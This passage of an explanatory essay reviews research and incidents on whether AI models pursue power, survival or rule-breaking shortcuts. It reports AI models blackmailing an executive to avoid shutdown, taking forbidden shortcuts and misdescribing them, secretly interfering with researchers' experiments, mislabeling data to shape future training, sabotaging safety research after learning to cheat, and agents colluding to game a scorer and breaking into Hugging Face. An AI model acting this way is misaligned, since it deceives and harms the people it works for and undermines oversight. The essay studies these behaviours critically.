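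The models' preferences are only partly reassuring. More capable models tended to dislike gaining power by force, with a few exceptions, but models of all sizes moderately liked gaining power in other ways. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation predicts.

The preferences of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text. So the goals of models, like those of people, are not drawn independently of one another, which matters when estimating how likely each goal is.

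The main weakness of Mazeika and colleagues' study is that it mostly measured stated preferences. A model with no preference between two options still had to choose one, and consistent answers might reflect a character the model has learned to play. The researchers acknowledge that a model whose questionnaire answers oppose a change to its values would not necessarily resist one.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' mistakes instead. They wanted to know whether a failing AI consistently aims at the wrong thing or just misses at random. Suppose a darts player always hits a spot 3 centimetres to the left of the bullseye. The squared error is 9, and all of it is *bias*, or consistent error. A second player alternates between 3 centimetres to the left and 1 centimetre to the right:

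- The average throw is 1 centimetre to the left, so the squared bias is 1.
- Each throw lands 2 centimetres from that average, so the *variance*, or inconsistent error, is 4.
- The total is 5, and variance makes up 80% of it.

Hägele and colleagues call this percentage *error-incoherence*. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was inconsistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about equally coherent or less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

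That conclusion relies on a percentage that can be misleading, because it measures variance as a share of total error. If a poor darts player has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a good one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, the good player's throws vary less. Yet the good player scores 80% for incoherence and the poor one scores 20%. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training rewards matched what people wanted. They worry that where rewards don't match, which is the situation Byrnes's argument is about, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

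The two studies are compatible. An agent can have clear goals and still badly carry out a long, complicated plan to achieve them. Such an agent is less likely to succeed at a takeover, but it could do a lot of damage trying.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by putting them to work in fictional companies. In the best-known test, a model reads the company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one version, models blackmailed the executive without being told to. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

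The result seems to support the claim that survival is useful for most goals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of reasoning in which the model wrote that its main goal was to serve American interests and that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". This is almost exactly Bostrom's argument for the claim.

But *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) points out that models also chose blackmail when their replacement would have the same goals. A system that wanted only to serve American interests would have had much less reason to object to such a replacement. The models might have doubted that the replacement would do as good a job, or wanted to survive for its own sake. Or they might have been continuing a familiar story in which an AI learns that people plan to switch it off and fights back.

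Kutasov and colleagues, who worked on the problem at Anthropic, think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail mostly because it responded to the test as if it were the opening of a drama, and did what AIs in fiction tend to do. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it had learned little about how to behave when it could act through tools. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

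Kutasov and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning wasn't the cause, because behaviour improved during it in their experiments. This evidence is weaker because they used tasks designed to teach harmlessness. Training on difficult programming tasks might have had a different effect.

The cause of the blackmail matters for predicting what other AIs will do, although The Next Web (2026) replied that it makes no difference to Kyle, who gets the same threatening message either way. If the model picked up the behavior from stories, training it on better stories and examples should help, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it did. If the model blackmails people because blackmail works, this training might hold only until the model has a strong enough reason to ignore it.

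Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the examples included good ethical reasoning. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. So the model could apply what it had learned about other people's dilemmas to its own. This is evidence against the idea that it had learned only to avoid getting caught in one kind of test.

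Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to The Next Web. In its technical report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic warned that the model often said it was being tested. The company did not trust the test results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs in which it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs in which it said it was a test. A score of zero could therefore mean that a model has better values, that it recognises the test, or both.

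### Breaking rules to get ordinary work done

A model may also break a rule because it misunderstood its instructions. In some early experiments, models working through simple maths problems often sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. A later analysis attributed much of this to unclear instructions. If a model is told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction matters more.

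In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove this confusion. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, but the model could find it while working. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

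Models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Each version had 210 runs:

| Version of the task | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
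| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The models mostly took shortcuts when they were useful. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless reduced its use from 17 cases to 1. When it was the only way to finish the task, its use rose from 4 cases to 37, although models still refused to take it in more than 80% of those runs. Emphasising the stakes made no difference. These results support the idea that models break rules as a means to an end, and are hard to explain as imitation of dramatic stories. Monitoring didn't reduce the number of shortcuts, so there is no sign that the models had learned to break rules only when nobody was watching.

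The total of 86 includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it slightly overstates the misconduct. But confusion can't explain most of the rest. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined the records and confirmed 83 shortcuts aimed at the task, and in 69 of these the model had opened the relevant rules first. Some models then misdescribed what they had done, for example by calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Only 11 of the 1,680 runs contained a clear remark about being tested, though models may have suspected it without saying so.

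Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, with rates of about 17% each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, although a model with a true rate of about 2% could also take none in 168 runs. In one task that was blocked by a shortfall of credits, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Models with similar abilities can therefore respond very differently to the same opportunity.

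A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the tasks where they had done worst. When the official procedure was blocked, they took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving them an approved way to report the problem and reminding them of the rules each reduced this to 4 of 18. An agent determined to finish by any means would have ignored both measures, so most of these shortcuts look more like poor judgement than ruthlessness.

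### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by He, Li and colleagues, introduced a test called InstrumentalEval to examine whether LLMs trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than other LLMs to pursue goals such as survival and acquiring resources. The comparison bears on how training changes the distribution of goals, but the models also differ in their data, size and other training.

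Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by following a single model through its training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages. Its reinforcement learning used tasks with answers that a computer can check. Another AI model judged whether its responses to the 76 scenarios in InstrumentalEval showed deception, resistance to shutdown or similar conduct:

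| Stage of training | Responses showing such conduct |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Finished model | 11.8% |

The rate went up before reinforcement learning began, rose a little further, and then fell well below where it had started. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. These results count against the claim that more reinforcement learning always makes models more inclined to seek power. However, Byrnes wanted to see models with so much of this training that human text hardly mattered any more, and these models don't meet that condition.

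The details are also uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with 88% for the finished model. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the model had learned to reason at greater length, some responses might have ended before the model gave its decision.

The scenarios test how a model describes what it would do more than what it actually does. In one, an AI organising a climate conference is asked how it would handle sceptics who might disrupt it, and is invited to consider subtle methods that people might not notice. A model that describes a sneaky plan in response may just be answering the question.

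### When the model's aim is a moral one

In some newer experiments, models deceived people for reasons that sound principled. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI company whose researchers wanted to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The AI agent working for them had objected on ethical grounds, and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the researchers' experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Most of those ten sometimes interfered openly, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

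Another experiment by the same team directly tested whether a model would break a rule because of the consequences. Models read transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance, and had to label whether the AI had followed it. The correct answer was always no.

- When the prompt said that developers would use "no" labels to train future models *out of* this behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time.
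- When it said that they would use "yes" labels that way instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%.

For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Only the stated consequences had changed, so they must have caused much of the difference. Some of the models also wrote that they wanted to protect the refusals. This is much stronger evidence than the blackmail test that models acted as a means to an end. But unclear instructions also contributed. With a stricter definition of following an instruction, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label only 6.7% of the time and usually refused to give a label.

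The models seemed to be protecting something they thought was good, so they weren't ruthless in the usual sense. But they deceived the people they worked for and tried to influence how developers would train future models. An AI that cares about others can therefore have reasons to undermine human control.

Other failures came from obedience. In a simulation where a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. DeepSeek V4 only had to do what the founder asked to cause harm, and needed no goal of its own.

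Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for situations that would make models fail, so their rates are not estimates of how often models fail in normal use. They also searched harder for some models' weak points than for others'. The labelling experiment, for example, used refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output stated that the experiment might be a test. The model secretly interfered in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, so test awareness doesn't seem to have made much difference.

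### From cheating to malice

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. They called this spread of bad conduct *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training doesn't simply switch off their safeguards. Other researchers produced the same effect in several model families by training them on bad medical or risky financial advice.

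Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect varied a great deal from question to question. They could partly predict which questions would lead to misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. This suggests that the training strengthens tendencies the model already has, as we would expect if models learn characters from text.

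In these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples on purpose. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a case closer to normal training. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where cheating would earn a high score. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers asked it to help with AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

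This experiment is the most direct evidence from current models for the fear that rewarding bad behavior makes a system behave worse in general. The researchers chose tasks where they knew cheating was possible and told the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal training has this effect.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, although it still cheated. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that models that cheated with permission scored about the same for other misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat.

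This result counts against the view that rewards alone determine what a system becomes. Both versions of the model earned rewards by cheating, but only the one without permission to cheat became much more malicious. Permission seems to have stopped the cheating from counting as a sign of the AI's character, as with the insecure code that users had asked for. The remedy works only because the model learned from people what permission means, so it offers little help with an AI that has never learned from human text.

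The remedy also has limits. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to get the same benefit by training a model on documents saying that this kind of cheating was compatible with good values. The model came to express that belief, even in debate, but the misconduct still spread. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts. A model could pass a developer's usual tests and still behave badly in other situations.

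### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI at first said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research then spent several days studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, most from 7 to 13 July.

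*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept their cheating. Others wanted particular solutions, or access to shared computers and accounts. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators describe as highly persistent.

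Of all the evidence from real systems, this case most closely matches the claim that harmless goals can lead to harm. The agents had an ordinary goal, solving test problems, and they targeted Hugging Face because it had something that might help them get a better score, not out of hostility. They also tried to gain access and resources because these would be useful, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

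The attack is harder to explain as imitation of a story, because the agents spent days on practical work towards a specific goal. Confusion over instructions may have played some part, since a cybersecurity test asks agents to break into things. But many of the agents knew that they were cheating and tried to make the results look legitimate, so they hadn't simply misunderstood what was allowed. They also knew that something was scoring them, and this made their behaviour worse, so test awareness can't excuse it.

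The agents' goals are still unclear. Some gave up their own attempts so that they could gather information for the others, which would make little sense if each cared only about its own score. They may have wanted the group to succeed, or they may have acted like a team because they had learned how teams behave. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. The 700 decisions to join weren't independent, since most of the agents came from the same model and all could read one another's messages.

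The investigators found no plan to take control of anything beyond what seemed useful for the test. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer. The agents did serious harm in pursuit of a narrow goal, but this was far from an attempt to disempower humanity. The investigation didn't cover everything they did before and after that week, and it is unknown how far they would have gone with greater abilities.

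### Newer models and everyday work

OpenAI built a test based on the incident to see whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been responsible for a small part of the attack, did so 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, never did. It also reports that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks.

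The simulation is useful because it involves the kind of work people actually give these models. Its results are less dramatic than the fall from 48% to zero. After a public disaster, a company will train its next model to avoid repeating it, so the model is more likely to pass a test based on that disaster than any other test. OpenAI says that test awareness limits what such results can show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol was.

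Anthropic's agents have also gone beyond their authorised limits in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, but found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in newer models. It admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious misconduct. Partly because of these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

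In everyday use, this kind of conduct is rare. In *Instrumental Choices*, models broke clear rules in only about 2% of runs when the official procedure worked, even though every task deliberately included a temptation to break them. Most real tasks contain no such temptation. But if a model handled 10 million tasks a day and seriously misbehaved in one out of every 100,000, it would still do so 100 times a day.

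Models' behavior in everyday work is also reassuring partly because honest methods usually succeed. In *Instrumental Choices*, models finished almost 99% of the tasks when the official procedure was available, so they had little to gain from a shortcut. They broke the rules about nine times as often when honest work could not succeed, and the attack on Hugging Face began after an agent decided that it couldn't solve its problem legitimately. An AI with a goal that people would never let it fully achieve would always be in that position.
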